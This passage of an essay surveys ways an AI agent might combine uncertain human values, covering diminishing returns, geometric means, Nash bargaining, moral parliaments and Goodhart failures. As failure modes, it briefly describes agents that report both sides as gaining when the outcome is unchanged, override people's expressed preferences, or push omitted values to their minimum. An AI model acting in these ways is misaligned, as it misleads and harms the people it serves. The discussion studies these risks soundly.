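The bounded function *x*/(1 + *x*) equals 1 − 1/(1 + *x*), which is the *r* = 2 curve moved one unit to the left, plus a constant. Because of the move, the first unit of a good is no longer infinitely urgent, so an agent with a small budget can ignore a value completely. With the weights above, beauty gets nothing at a budget of 1, and gets a share only once the budget passes about 1.37. With a large budget, the move hardly matters and the shares approach those for *r* = 2.

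With a smooth minimum, a value with a higher weight gets a fixed extra amount of the good. Maximising the smooth minimum is the same as maximising a weighted sum of −*e*^(−*kV*), because a logarithm doesn't change the order of the options. This function also has diminishing returns and a ceiling. If every value gets something, the gap between two scores at the best split is (1/*k*) · ln(*w*₁/*w*₂). With *k* at 10, happiness ends up 0.11 units ahead of beauty whether the budget is 1 or 100, so the gap is a tiny share of a large budget.

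| Rule | Shares with a budget of 1 | Shares with a budget of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Power formula, *r* = 2 | 39.7 / 22.9 / 37.4 | 39.7 / 22.9 / 37.4 |
| Bounded, *x*/(1 + *x*) | 54.4 / 0 / 45.6 | 39.9 / 22.6 / 37.5 |
| Smooth minimum, *k* = 10 | 37.4 / 26.4 / 36.2 | 33.4 / 33.3 / 33.4 |

Someone who chooses a smooth minimum for a very powerful agent has more or less chosen equality between the values, whatever weights they assigned.

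A ceiling makes the most difference for a value like total well-being, which can grow without limit. Consider an agent that puts 1% of the weight on total well-being and 99% on average well-being, and applies a logarithm to each. The average is 50, and the agent could add any number of people with a well-being of 10. Adding them can never bring the average below 10, so the loss from the lower average is limited, while the logarithm of the total keeps rising. The agent would therefore accept the larger population eventually, though only once the total had grown by a factor of about 10^69. If *x*/(1 + *x*) were applied to both values instead, total well-being could contribute at most 0.01, and bringing the average down to 10 would lose about 0.07, so no number of extra people would be enough.

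The drawback of a ceiling is that an agent near it cares little about further gains. Under *x*/(1 + *x*), going from 1,000 units to 2,000 adds only about 0.0005. If the good is happy lives, many people would say the second thousand matter far more than that.

### A robot that gets slightly bored

Armstrong shows in *When Goodharting is optimal* how little curvature it takes to change an agent's behaviour. Without diminishing returns, his robot goes to the likelier of two rewarding squares and stays there. He then makes each square slightly less rewarding the more the robot has used it. If the robot has already spent *n* turns on the left square, the next turn there is worth

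1 / (log(*n*) + 1)

instead of 1, and the same goes for the right. With natural logarithms, a turn is worth about 0.30 after ten turns, 0.13 after a thousand and 0.07 after a million. Armstrong calls this almost linear, which is fair for large *n*, where the value of a turn hardly changes from one to the next.

He also gives the robot a discount rate, which works like a small chance of the experiment ending on each turn. Without it, there is no best policy, because the robot would ideally spend infinitely many turns on the left and then infinitely many on the right.

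With these changes, the best policy visits both squares infinitely often for any discount rate, as long as both reward functions have nonzero probability. If the robot stayed on the left forever, the value of each further turn there would shrink towards zero, while a turn on the right would keep its value. Eventually, it would be better to move to the right square than to stay.

"Sooner or later" can be a very long time, though. If the robot is 99% confident in the left function, a turn on the left is worth more than even a fresh turn on the right until the robot has spent *e*^98 turns there, which is more than 10^42. The split is still lopsided at 60-40. Ignoring what it loses by crossing, the robot has spent about 52 turns on the left by the time it has spent 10 on the right, and about 52,000 by the time it has spent 1,000. In the budget formula, *r* for this model is 1/(log(*n*) + 1),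 which keeps shrinking as the robot goes on. Armstrong's result rules out permanent neglect of the less likely function, but giving each value a decent share would take more curvature.

Armstrong argues that people fear an agent that maximises one thing because they know their values aren't linear, as his example of friendship without fun illustrates. If their values were linear, and other problems such as missing values were solved, he argues, they would have nothing to fear from the outcome. He also argues that if a small loss of one thing and a small gain of another leave a world exactly as good as before, making the same trade a million times larger will typically leave it much worse. He regards a universe with no humans or human-like beings as a failure, rather than as a zero that gains in other things could offset.

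Diminishing returns are only one of four conditions he sets for not worrying unduly about Goodhart failure. The other three are that the agent uses a weighted mix of the candidate value functions rather than only the most likely one, that it normalises them, and that the mix includes an ideal function without giving it an unfairly low probability. He thinks this last condition is the hardest to guarantee.

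A commenter objected that the exact shape of the diminishing returns may be hard to infer, and that getting the rate wrong could bring back a milder form of the original problem. Averaging over several possible rates doesn't obviously help. Say an agent is unsure whether a value rises with the square root of *x* or with ln(1 + *x*). At a million units, the next unit is worth 500 times as much under the square root, so the square root determines nearly every choice. Armstrong's answer was to renormalise the candidates so that the slowly diminishing ones don't dominate. That helps, but somebody then has to choose another scale.

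### A thousand things that might matter

The robot knows both of the things that might matter, but in Armstrong's second model, from 2018, the agent with 1,000 units of effort can identify only five of the 105 things people care about. The other 100 are among 1,000 candidates, and the agent can't tell which. Every variable starts at zero and rises with the square root of the effort the agent spends on it.

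Armstrong compares three targets. If the agent maximises the mean of the five known variables, it neglects all the others. If it maximises the expected mean of all 105, it has a reason to spend something on every candidate, since each has a one in ten chance of mattering. If it maximises the expected minimum of the 105, it must attend to whichever important variable is doing worst. The square-root rule determines how much it spends in each case.

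| What the agent maximises | Spent on each known variable | Spent on each candidate | Level of known variables | Level of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the known five | 200 | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |
| Expected mean of all 105 | 67 | 0.67 | 8.2 | 0.82 |
| Expected minimum of all 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second row follows from the share formula at *r* = 1/2, which squares relative weights. Each candidate has a tenth of the weight of a known variable, so it gets a hundredth as much spending. There are so many candidates that together they still get two-thirds of the budget.

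Armstrong then makes some of the candidates "stiff": they take 40 times as much effort to raise to a given level. He varies the number of stiff candidates from 1 to 99, so at least one of the hundred that matter is always ordinary. The agent that maximises the expected mean leaves the stiff candidates barely above zero, because the same effort raises the ordinary ones more. Armstrong finds this unsatisfactory because he thinks value is fragile.

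The agent that maximises the expected minimum behaves differently. In Armstrong's account, when there are only a few stiff variables, it mostly neglects them on the chance that none of them matters. The chance that people care about at least one grows with the number of stiff variables, reaching nearly 99% at 40. From then on, the agent in effect tries to keep all 1,005 variables at the same level, which falls as more of them become stiff. Armstrong says this is much closer to what people would want and doesn't feel like Goodhart failure at all.

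His figures don't quite fit this account. If a stiff variable needs 40 times the resources to reach the same level as the others, bringing a single one up to that level would take about 4% of the budget and lower everything else by about 2%, while neglecting it would carry a 10% risk of a minimum near zero. So the agent should look after stiff variables from the start. The pattern he describes does appear if the same resources raise a stiff variable only a fortieth as far, which under a square-root rule means it needs 1,600 times the resources to reach the same level. In both cases the agent ends up protecting the stiff variables, so his main point still holds.

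But this protection leaves the five things that people certainly care about at a level of 1, when they could have reached 14, and nine-tenths of the effort on the candidates goes to things that don't matter. Whether this is wise depends on whether an outcome is really only as good as the lowest of the 105 variables. Armstrong says that a smooth minimum, or a mixture of smooth and strict minimums, would also work and would allow less cautious trade-offs.

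The agent also starts with a complete list of candidates and knows that more of each is never bad. Armstrong admits that a variable people might want either high or low would be harder to handle, and that drawing up the list is itself a challenge.

### Multiplying the values together

The *r* = 1 row of the budget table has a defender of its own. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant (2022), in *The Geometric Expectation*, argues that people add and average too readily in cases where they ought to multiply. A weighted geometric mean of several scores is

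*G* = *V*₁^*w*₁ × *V*₂^*w*₂ × … × *Vₙ*^*wₙ*,

with weights that sum to 1. Its logarithm is the weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores. The option with the highest *G* is therefore also the one with the highest sum of logarithms, which is the rule at *r* = 1. If friendship and fun have equal weights, a universe with one unit of each scores 1. One with 1.9 units of friendship and 0.1 of fun scores about 0.44, and one with two units of friendship and no fun scores 0.

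Garrabrant starts by observing that people in different fields keep finding reasons to maximise an expected logarithm. Gamblers who follow the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to stake, maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which stops them risking everything on one bet. Forecasters do the same with their expected score when they are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. A well-known solution to bargaining problems has the same form. Garrabrant thinks the logarithm makes all of these look more complicated than they are, since each one maximises a geometric mean. He also hypothesises that evolution has inclined humans to reason in this way.

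The coincidence is fairly weak evidence about values. The Kelly rule works because wealth multiplies from one bet to the next, so a gambler who loses everything once has nothing left to bet. There is no comparable reason why friendship and fun must multiply.

A better argument for the geometric mean (*r* = 1) is that changing the scale used to measure a value doesn't change that value's weight. Suppose someone records happiness from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1. In a plain weighted sum, this multiplies the weight of happiness by 100. At *r* = 2 it divides the weight by 100, because happiness now looks plentiful, and its share of the budget falls from about 40% to 6%. In general, multiplying a value's scores by *c* multiplies its weight by *c*^(1−*r*), which equals 1 for every *c* only at *r* = 1. So an agent that uses the geometric mean can combine values without finding an exchange rate between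 their units, which was Gustafsson's main worry about adding theories together.

The agent still has to decide where each scale starts. A commenter on *The Geometric Expectation* describes a coin flip that pays either one cent or $100. The geometric mean of the prizes is $1, which is far too low a price for the bet. But someone with $1,000 in the bank should count the whole balance, and then the geometric mean is $1,048.81, close to the ordinary average of about $1,050. Another commenter pointed out that scores can't be negative, though many things people might want to maximise can be. Adding a constant to a bounded score fixes that, but the choice of constant affects the result.

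The choice of zero point can have a large effect. With equal weights on friendship and fun, the geometric mean splits a budget of 1 evenly. If the zero for friendship is set half a unit lower, friendship scores 0.5 before it receives anything, and its share drops to 25%. If the zero is set a full unit lower, friendship gets nothing. An empty bank account is a natural zero for money, but it is much less clear what would count as zero freedom.

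Garrabrant applies the idea to individuals in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* (2022). He mostly discusses a married couple who want to be fair to each other, but thinks a single person can sensibly treat their own different kinds of preference the same way. His rule takes the expected score for each value, then the geometric mean of those scores. This lets an agent compromise even when it cannot divide anything. Suppose it must choose either a concert hall or a playground for a single plot of land. Each option leaves one value at zero, so its geometric mean is zero. Tossing a fair coin gives each value an expected score of 0.5, so the coin toss scores 0.5 and is the better choice. Garrabrant accepts that such an agent breaks the independence axiom, one of the standard axioms of rational choice.

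Alfred Harwood, in *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics*, similarly proposes handling risk by taking the geometric mean over the possible outcomes of a choice, rather than over a person's values. A commenter on Garrabrant's essay liked this kind of averaging because it gives more intuitive answers to Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises a huge sum in return. Suppose the wallet holds $100 of the person's $1,000, and the person believes there is a one in a million chance that the stranger will pay. By the ordinary average, a promise of a little over $100 million justifies handing over the wallet. By the geometric mean, the promised sum would need more than 45,000 digits. A large enough promise would still work, because the geometric mean grows without limit as the promised sum increases.

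### Values that oppose each other

All these methods work best when values merely compete for the same resources. In the discussion under *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong says diminishing returns ease the conflict when progress on one value makes the other harder to achieve, but can't solve it when progress on one undoes the other.

Each of the robot's hostile squares gained far more for one function than it lost for the other, so an agent with diminishing returns could spend half its time on each and both functions would come out ahead. This would not work if each square gave 1 point by one function and −1 by the other. Splitting the time equally would then give both functions an average of zero, the same as if the robot had never moved. An agent with strongly diminishing returns would still avoid both extremes, since a loss counts for more than an equal gain, but it could not partly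 satisfy both functions because there would be no net gain to share.

Something similar happens when the value of creating happy people conflicts with negative utilitarianism. If an agent created half as many happy people as it could, a negative utilitarian would see a great deal of avoidable suffering, and someone who wants flourishing lives would see only half as many as there could have been.

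Armstrong adds that the label depends on the starting point. He measures gains and losses from a world where nobody tries to raise or lower either value, and he admits that such defaults are often subjective. If a negative utilitarian measured from the worst possible world instead, the half-sized population would be an improvement, and the conflict would look like an ordinary division of a budget. An agent could then report that both sides had gained, although the outcome was the same.

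### When a neglected value becomes a veto

At *r* = 1, a value at zero contributes the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. Its contribution is also minus infinity for every *r* above 1. An option that scores zero on any value therefore ranks below every option that scores above zero on all of them, however high its other scores are. With the weights from the budget example, an agent would prefer scores of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 to scores of 0.99, 0 and 0.99.

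People who believe value is fragile may welcome this veto, but it applies however small the weight is. If a person gives some minor tradition a weight of 0.001, an agent using the geometric mean would still reject any future without it, even a wonderful one. Yet the same agent would be almost satisfied with a trace of the tradition. One-millionth raised to the power 0.001 is about 0.986, so keeping only a millionth of the tradition lowers the total score by just 1.4%. It is hard to think of a value where a trace is nearly as good as the whole but losing that trace is a catastrophe.

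The veto can also leave an agent without guidance. If every option scores zero on at least one value, the geometric mean rates them all at zero, so the agent cannot use it to tell a mild disappointment from a disaster.

With *r* between 0 and 1 there is no veto, because a value at zero contributes zero rather than minus infinity. The first unit of each good is still extremely urgent, so an agent that can divide its budget freely will give some to every value. With equal weights and *r* = 1/2, four units of friendship and no fun are exactly as good as one unit of each. This range therefore seems safer when the budget can't be divided freely. Someone who thinks no amount of friendship could replace fun would have to accept the veto or use a ceiling.

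Some people's values can lead the agent to veto every compromise. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* describes people who strongly prefer 100% total utilitarianism to a mixture of 99.99% total utilitarianism and 0.01% something else. Armstrong suggests treating this preference as a separate value, a wish for a simple population ethics, which no mixture satisfies even partly. If an agent scored this value 1 for purity and 0 for anything else, every compromise would contain a zero, and the agent would veto them all at *r* = 1 or more. It would usually veto the pure option too, because that option would leave some other value at zero.

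The same essay describes a milder version of the problem. An AI predicts that a person is equally likely to end up caring a lot or very little about something, and gives it a weight in the middle. Whichever way the person turns out, the AI will be pursuing something they don't quite believe in.

A strict minimum takes the veto further, and Armstrong had turned against using one by 2021, when he wrote *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. There he sorts variables into three groups. Some are ordinary goods, which an agent can trade against one another at a steady rate. Others, like the existence of conscious minds, are necessary, and losing one makes the rest worthless. The third group, which includes suffering, contains variables that can become disastrous if they go too far in the wrong direction.

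Suppose an agent doesn't know which candidates are truly necessary, and one of them has already failed. An agent that maximises the minimum acts as though everything were already lost. Armstrong points out that there is no limit to the ordinary goods it might give up for a minute chance of restoring the failed candidate. A weighted mix avoids this. If one candidate in ten is truly necessary, the failure of any one of them reduces the expected value from ordinary goods by about a tenth, and the agent will give up a proportionate amount to prevent it.

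Armstrong also makes a general argument against minimum rules. Anyone who prefers such a rule must have some reason, such as a particular disaster that a weighted mix would risk. But then they could estimate how bad the disaster is and include that in the mix, so that the agent can also weigh it against everything else. Armstrong says he hasn't fully proved this. One commenter offered a possible exception, in which an enemy has placed landmines to do the most damage. A driver who can't predict where they are should plan for the worst placement.

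The argument implies that only some values should have a veto, so a single *r* for all of them is probably too crude. But an agent could put a value in the wrong group. Armstrong says that getting the number of necessary variables slightly wrong usually does little harm, because it only rescales parts of the total. If the agent treats a necessary variable as an ordinary good, however, it may sacrifice that variable for more of something else. If it doesn't recognise that a variable can become disastrous, it may push that variable to a terrible level for a small gain.

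## Bargaining between values, avoiding the unfamiliar case, or waiting

A compromise with diminishing returns requires someone to choose how fast the returns diminish and which values, if any, get a veto. An agent could instead ask what deal negotiators would reach if each represented one of the values. It could also avoid cases where the values conflict, or delay the decision until people understand their own values better.

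### Maximising the product of the gains

In a bargaining problem, more than one deal would benefit both parties. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of their gains over a fallback point, which is what each would get without a deal.

Suppose happiness and freedom each have a representative, and there are three options. The first scores 1 for happiness and 0 for freedom, the second scores the reverse, and the third scores 0.7 for both. If both values score 0 without a deal, the products of the two scores are 0, 0 and 0.49. Tossing a coin between the first two options would give each value an expected score of 0.5, for a product of 0.25. The Nash solution is therefore the third option, which has the highest product.

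Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply this to an agent who is unsure which moral theory is right. The theories are the parties, and the agent's credence in each one sets its bargaining power. The agent maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × … × (*uₙ* − *dₙ*)^*pₙ*,

where *u* is an option's score by a theory, *d* is that theory's fallback score and *p* is the credence in it. With every fallback at zero, this is the weighted geometric mean that Garrabrant favours.

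Like that mean, the rule needs no exchange rate between theories. It also avoids My Favourite Theory's counting problem, because if the agent splits a theory into two identical copies, the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent.

In the example, the Nash rule and a weighted sum of the same scores both select the third option, the compromise, whenever happiness has between 30% and 70% of the weight. They differ outside that range. If happiness has 80% of the weight, the weighted sum selects the pure happiness option, while the Nash rule selects a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the compromise and a one-third chance of pure happiness.

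### What happens without a deal

In a wage negotiation, there is usually a fact about what each side will do if the talks fail, but there is no such fact about one person's values. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the bargaining a metaphor and list several possible fallback points. One gives each theory the lowest score it could get from any available option. Another is the expected result of picking a theory at random, with probability equal to the agent's credence in it, and letting it determine the choice. A third is whatever would happen if the agent did nothing. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, first gives each theory a share of the agent's resources in proportion to credence. This suggests a further fallback, in which each theory's representative spends its own share.

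*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes the case of Jane, who wants to give away her savings and is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence. On the first theory she should fund a fertility programme that would lead to two more births, and on the second she should fund contraception that would lead to two fewer. If she splits the money between the two programmes, their effects on the number of births cancel out. Malaria nets are better than nothing on both theories, so the paper concludes that she should spend all her savings on nets.

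Now suppose Jane has 70% credence in total utilitarianism and 30% in anti-natalism. Spending everything on fertility scores 10 by the first theory and −10 by the second, contraception scores the reverse, and nets score 3 by both. Each score rises in proportion to spending. A weighted sum would put all the money into fertility, which scores 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, against 3 for nets. The Nash rule splits the money between fertility and nets, in proportions that depend on the fallback.

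| Without a deal | Fallback scores | Spent on fertility | Spent on nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane does nothing | 0 and 0 | 3% | 97% |
| Each theory gets its worst available score | −10 and −10 | 14% | 86% |
| Each theory's representative spends its share | 4 and −4 | 42% | 58% |

Total utilitarianism does best in the last row because its representative, with 70% of the money, would outspend whoever held the other 30% and so could reject a deal that put everything into nets. Someone has to choose a row, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no uniquely compelling way to choose one.

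Some fallbacks also let a terrible option influence the choice. In another of their examples, Abdullah has to choose between grant proposals and is unsure whether animals matter morally. Cash transfers score 10 on a theory that counts all sentient creatures and 10 on one that counts only humans. Fighting an infectious disease scores 15 and 9, and leaflets promoting veganism score 20 and 0. With equal credences and the lowest available scores as the fallback, fighting the disease has the largest product of gains. Then a fourth applicant proposes painful experiments on rats, which score −50 and 0. Nobody would fund them, but they lower the fallback for the all-species theory from 10 to −50. The product is now 60 × 10 = 600 for cash transfers and 65 × 9 = 585 for fighting the disease, so the choice switches to cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the lowest scores only from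 options on the Pareto frontier, which excludes the experiments.

A bad fallback can even let a theory with very little credence decide the outcome. Suppose an agent has 99% credence in one theory and 1% in another. Each theory gives its preferred option a score of 1 and the other option 0, while no deal scores −1,000 on the first theory and 0 on the second. The Nash rule then chooses the option that the 1% theory prefers, because both options are so much better than no deal on the first theory that the difference between them barely affects the product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether real cases meet the conditions for this. They think the Nash rule is still somewhat better than a weighted sum at resisting unlikely theories with enormous stakes.

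### One decision or two

The result can also depend on whether choices are treated as one decision or several. Jenny can either kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars either to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The scores below are from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt.

| Jenny's choices | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
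|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk, kill one | 10 | −10 |
| Extinction risk, let two die | 9 | 9 |
| Homeless people, kill one | −9 | −9 |
| Homeless people, let two die | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats this as a single decision, the Nash rule picks the second row, which is nearly the best outcome by both theories. If she takes the choices separately, each theory ranks a different option first in each choice, so under the rule she tosses a coin both times. Her expected score by each theory is then zero, and she has a one in four chance of getting the combination that scores −9 by both. A weighted sum with a fixed exchange rate gives the same answer either way, as long as the theories treat the two issues as separate.

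Jenny could avoid the problem by considering every decision in her life at once, but nobody can do that. An AI system might be able to consider more decisions at once than a person could, but it still couldn't consider all of them.

Another objection concerns someone who is unsure how to weigh poverty against animal suffering and wants to give half their money to each. Under the Nash rule, that split is exactly as good as tossing a coin to decide where all the money goes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would be just as happy with the coin. An agent that applied a square root to each outcome's scores would prefer the split, since half the money would score about 0.71 for each cause, while the coin toss would have an expected score of 0.5 for each. So anyone who compromises because they want several values partly satisfied in the same world should prefer diminishing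 returns to bargaining.

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining to be worse than a weighted sum that normalises the theories. When they published the paper in 2024, they called the comparison an open question.

### A parliament of values

In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote. A person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on existential risk, because the utilitarian delegates would give up their influence on other issues in exchange for those donations.

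Bostrom added a trick to stop a majority from ignoring everyone else. The delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so even a large bloc has reason to offer concessions. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, use the same trick and argue that it preserves the incentive to compromise without the risk of drawing an option that almost nobody wanted.

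The trick protects minorities only when the delegates have something to trade. If there are two options and no possible compromise, a bloc with 51 of 100 delegates wins every time, much as if the agent had followed its favourite theory.

Newberry and Ord's main argument for the parliament is that a weighted sum tends to choose extreme options. Suppose each of two extreme options scores 1 by one theory and 0 by the other, and a compromise scores 0.4 by both. A weighted sum never chooses the compromise, whatever the weights. Newberry and Ord suggest that some versions of the parliament could choose it, but this seems unlikely under their own voting rule. If the delegates were evenly divided, each side would expect 0.5 from a lottery between the extremes, so delegates who cared only about expected scores would reject a compromise worth 0.4.

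Their worked example shows how much the method leaves open. Kira is choosing dinner, and her parliament has 40 delegates who care only about human welfare, 30 who also count vertebrates, 10 who count all animals, and 20 who forbid eating pork. Pork pie is best under her favourite theory, since she would enjoy it most, while linguine with clams is the option most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. But only ten delegates strongly object to the clams, so the other ninety could just as plausibly agree on the linguine. The outcome depends on how the delegates negotiate, and Newberry and Ord concede that specifying this completely might be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

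They also accept that the parliament's choices can go round in a circle. Suppose three theories have equal numbers of delegates and rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. A series of separate votes could therefore lead to a result that every theory ranks below another available one. Putting everything into a single vote would solve this, but the decision would be too complicated to be of practical use.

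### Keeping out of ambiguous situations

Bargaining and mixing both assume that the agent has to make a choice in an unfamiliar case. Armstrong has proposed that the agent should usually try to avoid such cases.

Armstrong's example is a race of conscious beings who were created to serve and want to do so. People normally associate slavery with coercion, but nobody is forcing these beings to serve. Some immediate choices are still easy, since Armstrong sees no point in freeing willing slaves. It is much less clear whether anyone should change what they want, or whether subtle manipulation would be more acceptable than force. He thinks it would be better not to create such a race. Robots without consciousness could do the work, just as lab-grown meat could replace an animal bred to want to be eaten.

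He would therefore add a default penalty to worlds where the usual associations between a person's concepts break down. The penalty would apply only to moral ambiguity, so a future with spaceships and much the same morality as today would not be penalised, however strange the technology. A future full of imperfect digital copies of people might be, because it would be unclear whether human flourishing had survived.

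Suppose an agent scores worlds from 0 to 1 and subtracts a penalty of 0.1 from ambiguous ones. It would prefer a familiar world that scores 0.8 to an ambiguous world that scores 0.85 before the penalty, but it would still prefer an ambiguous world that scores 0.95 to the familiar one. Somebody has to choose the size of the penalty, and a large one would rule out most big improvements.

Armstrong admits that this partly overrides the person, who may never have expressed any such caution. He also accepts that it creates a bias towards the status quo, but argues that it is better to be prudent than reckless when deciding what someone's values are. Other preferences can outweigh the penalty. He notes that traditional associations around sexuality have already broken down, and that people may, on reflection, be perfectly content with the result. But that reflection came partly from living through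 the change. An agent applying the penalty beforehand would have had less evidence that people would approve, so the rule is most likely to block changes that people come to value only after they happen.

Avoiding unfamiliar cases also helps little once one has arisen. If a race born to serve already exists, the agent still has to decide how to treat it. The AI alignment writer Charlie Steiner, in *Goodhart: Endgame*, supports caution about leaving familiar situations, but notes that it could mean giving up a lot for anyone who wants to renovate the galaxy. A commenter on his essay pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and people want AI to invent new things. If every option carries the same penalty for being unfamiliar, the penalty doesn't affect which one is best, and the agent still has to choose between values.

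### Waiting for better ways to reason about values

Wei Dai objects to settling the matter now. In a discussion with Armstrong, he pointed out that Armstrong's plan for combining a person's preferences assumes there is no moral truth independent of human attitudes. If that assumption is wrong and, for example, total utilitarianism is true, a compromise might devote only a small fraction of the universe's resources to it, which Dai considers a terrible outcome. With logarithmic returns, total utilitarianism would get 45% of the resources in Armstrong's example, but only 0.1% if it were one of a thousand equally weighted values.

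Dai has a small hope that people will first work out how to do philosophy well, with results that most philosophically sophisticated people find clearly right, as happened with the methods of mathematics and science. If they don't, he thinks the world will probably need to coordinate to keep competition between AI developers from locking in human values too early. He is wary of relying on people's own views about how to settle their values, because many of those views seem terrible to him. He would worry less about someone like William MacAskill, but MacAskill would want to work out his values by doing philosophy, so the AI would still have to learn how to do philosophy.

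Armstrong replied that he wants an adequate outcome and doesn't believe a best one exists. He isn't opposed to moral truth in principle. If strong evidence for it turned up, the AI could include it when combining preferences, or tell people about it and let their preferences change. He expects MacAskill would see why the AI had built the result it did but find it somewhat ad hoc. Where people hold bad views about how to settle their values, Armstrong would give more weight to their ordinary preferences.

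The reply works only if the evidence arrives before the agent does something irreversible. Dai's objection is therefore strongest against a permanent division of the universe's resources, and much weaker against a compromise that people could revise. For everyday choices, waiting is often impossible. MacAskill and colleagues don't expect anyone to resolve the hard moral questions soon, "but we still need to act now". Another participant in the discussion with Dai added that people will at some point have to hand control to a procedure for reflection they have specified in advance. Waiting might give them a better procedure, but they would still have to choose it.

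Steiner doubts that there is a hidden answer to wait for. Even if we knew the exact state of someone's brain, what we inferred about their wants would depend on which model of the person we chose. Several models can fit the same brain acceptably, and he doesn't think an AI should treat them as rival guesses about a single set of true values. In a discussion under his *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, he gives the example of someone who wants to be healthy. An AI could model this as a wish for health in general or as a wish for organs in a particular state. Both models might lead to the same treatment with today's medicine, but with better technology the first might allow the person to become a cyborg while the second ruled it out.

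Some models are still better than others on this view, and Steiner judges them largely by how people want an AI to model them. He accepts that this is circular. The standard is also hard to reconcile with his remark, in the same comments, that people often suggest ways of reasoning about their preferences that would be disastrous if an AI followed them. An AI using his approach would need a way to tell which of those wishes to respect, and he lists learning such higher-order preferences among the problems he hasn't solved.

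## How badly does maximisation fail when the chosen value is slightly wrong?

An agent that can neither wait nor avoid unfamiliar cases has to act on some description of the person's values, and that description will contain mistakes. The main argument against maximising one value is that small mistakes become disastrous when a powerful agent optimises hard. The harm depends largely on the kind of mistake, since leaving out a value can ruin the outcome but measuring one noisily often does little damage.

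### Noisy scores and broken relationships

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides Goodhart failures into four types. In the mildest, called regressional, an agent that picks the option with the highest score tends to pick one whose score is too high by mistake. Suppose an agent compares many plans by an estimate of how happy each would make someone, and that true happiness and the errors in the estimate follow bell curves of equal width. A plan that scores 10 points above average will typically be only 5 points better than average. No imperfect measure can avoid this, but the agent should still choose the plan with the highest score, because a higher score predicts more happiness.

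Extremal failure is more serious. It occurs when pursuing a high score takes the agent into conditions where the score no longer tracks the goal. Suppose *x* extra hours of leisure a week are worth *x* − *x*²/100 points to someone who has never had more than five. Five hours are worth 4.75 points, so the person could reasonably conclude that each hour is worth about one point. In fact the benefit peaks at 50 hours and is gone by 100, so an agent that maximised leisure would do no good. The relationship can also change abruptly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low above the speeds it was built for, so its highest readings no longer predict storm damage.

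In causal failure, an action raises the score without affecting the goal, as when a teacher changes students' grades instead of teaching them. In adversarial failure, other people exploit the measure for their own ends. According to a well-known story, people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

The extremal type matters most in unfamiliar cases. Alexander's universe of rats on heroin is an example, because euphoria and a good life go together only under ordinary conditions.

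### A target that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose target includes only some of them. They assume that:

- The person cares about *L* attributes, and more of any attribute is better.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls.
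- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The agent's target depends on fewer than *L* attributes and rises with each of them, and the agent pushes it as high as it will go.

If the agent settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly without affecting the target, then spend the freed resources on an attribute that the target includes. That would raise the score, so the agent would not yet have reached the best state by its target. The agent doesn't need to have anything against the omitted attributes to minimise them.

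Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the target. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four attributes' levels cannot add up to more than 100. The figures below show one path the system could take if no attribute can fall below zero.

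| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Target | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system does some good at first, which makes the mistake hard to notice. By the end, it has maximised its target and left the designers worse off than when they started.

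Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the omitted attributes can fall low enough, the agent will eventually push the person's utility below any given level. This holds for every incomplete target when moving the world far enough in any direction leads to states that are infeasible or bad.

Given some technical assumptions, this condition holds if each attribute adds less and less utility per unit of resources. So an incomplete target is most dangerous for people whose values have strongly diminishing returns. If someone values two goods equally, however much of each there is, an agent that neglects one of them may do no harm, provided both take the same resources to produce.

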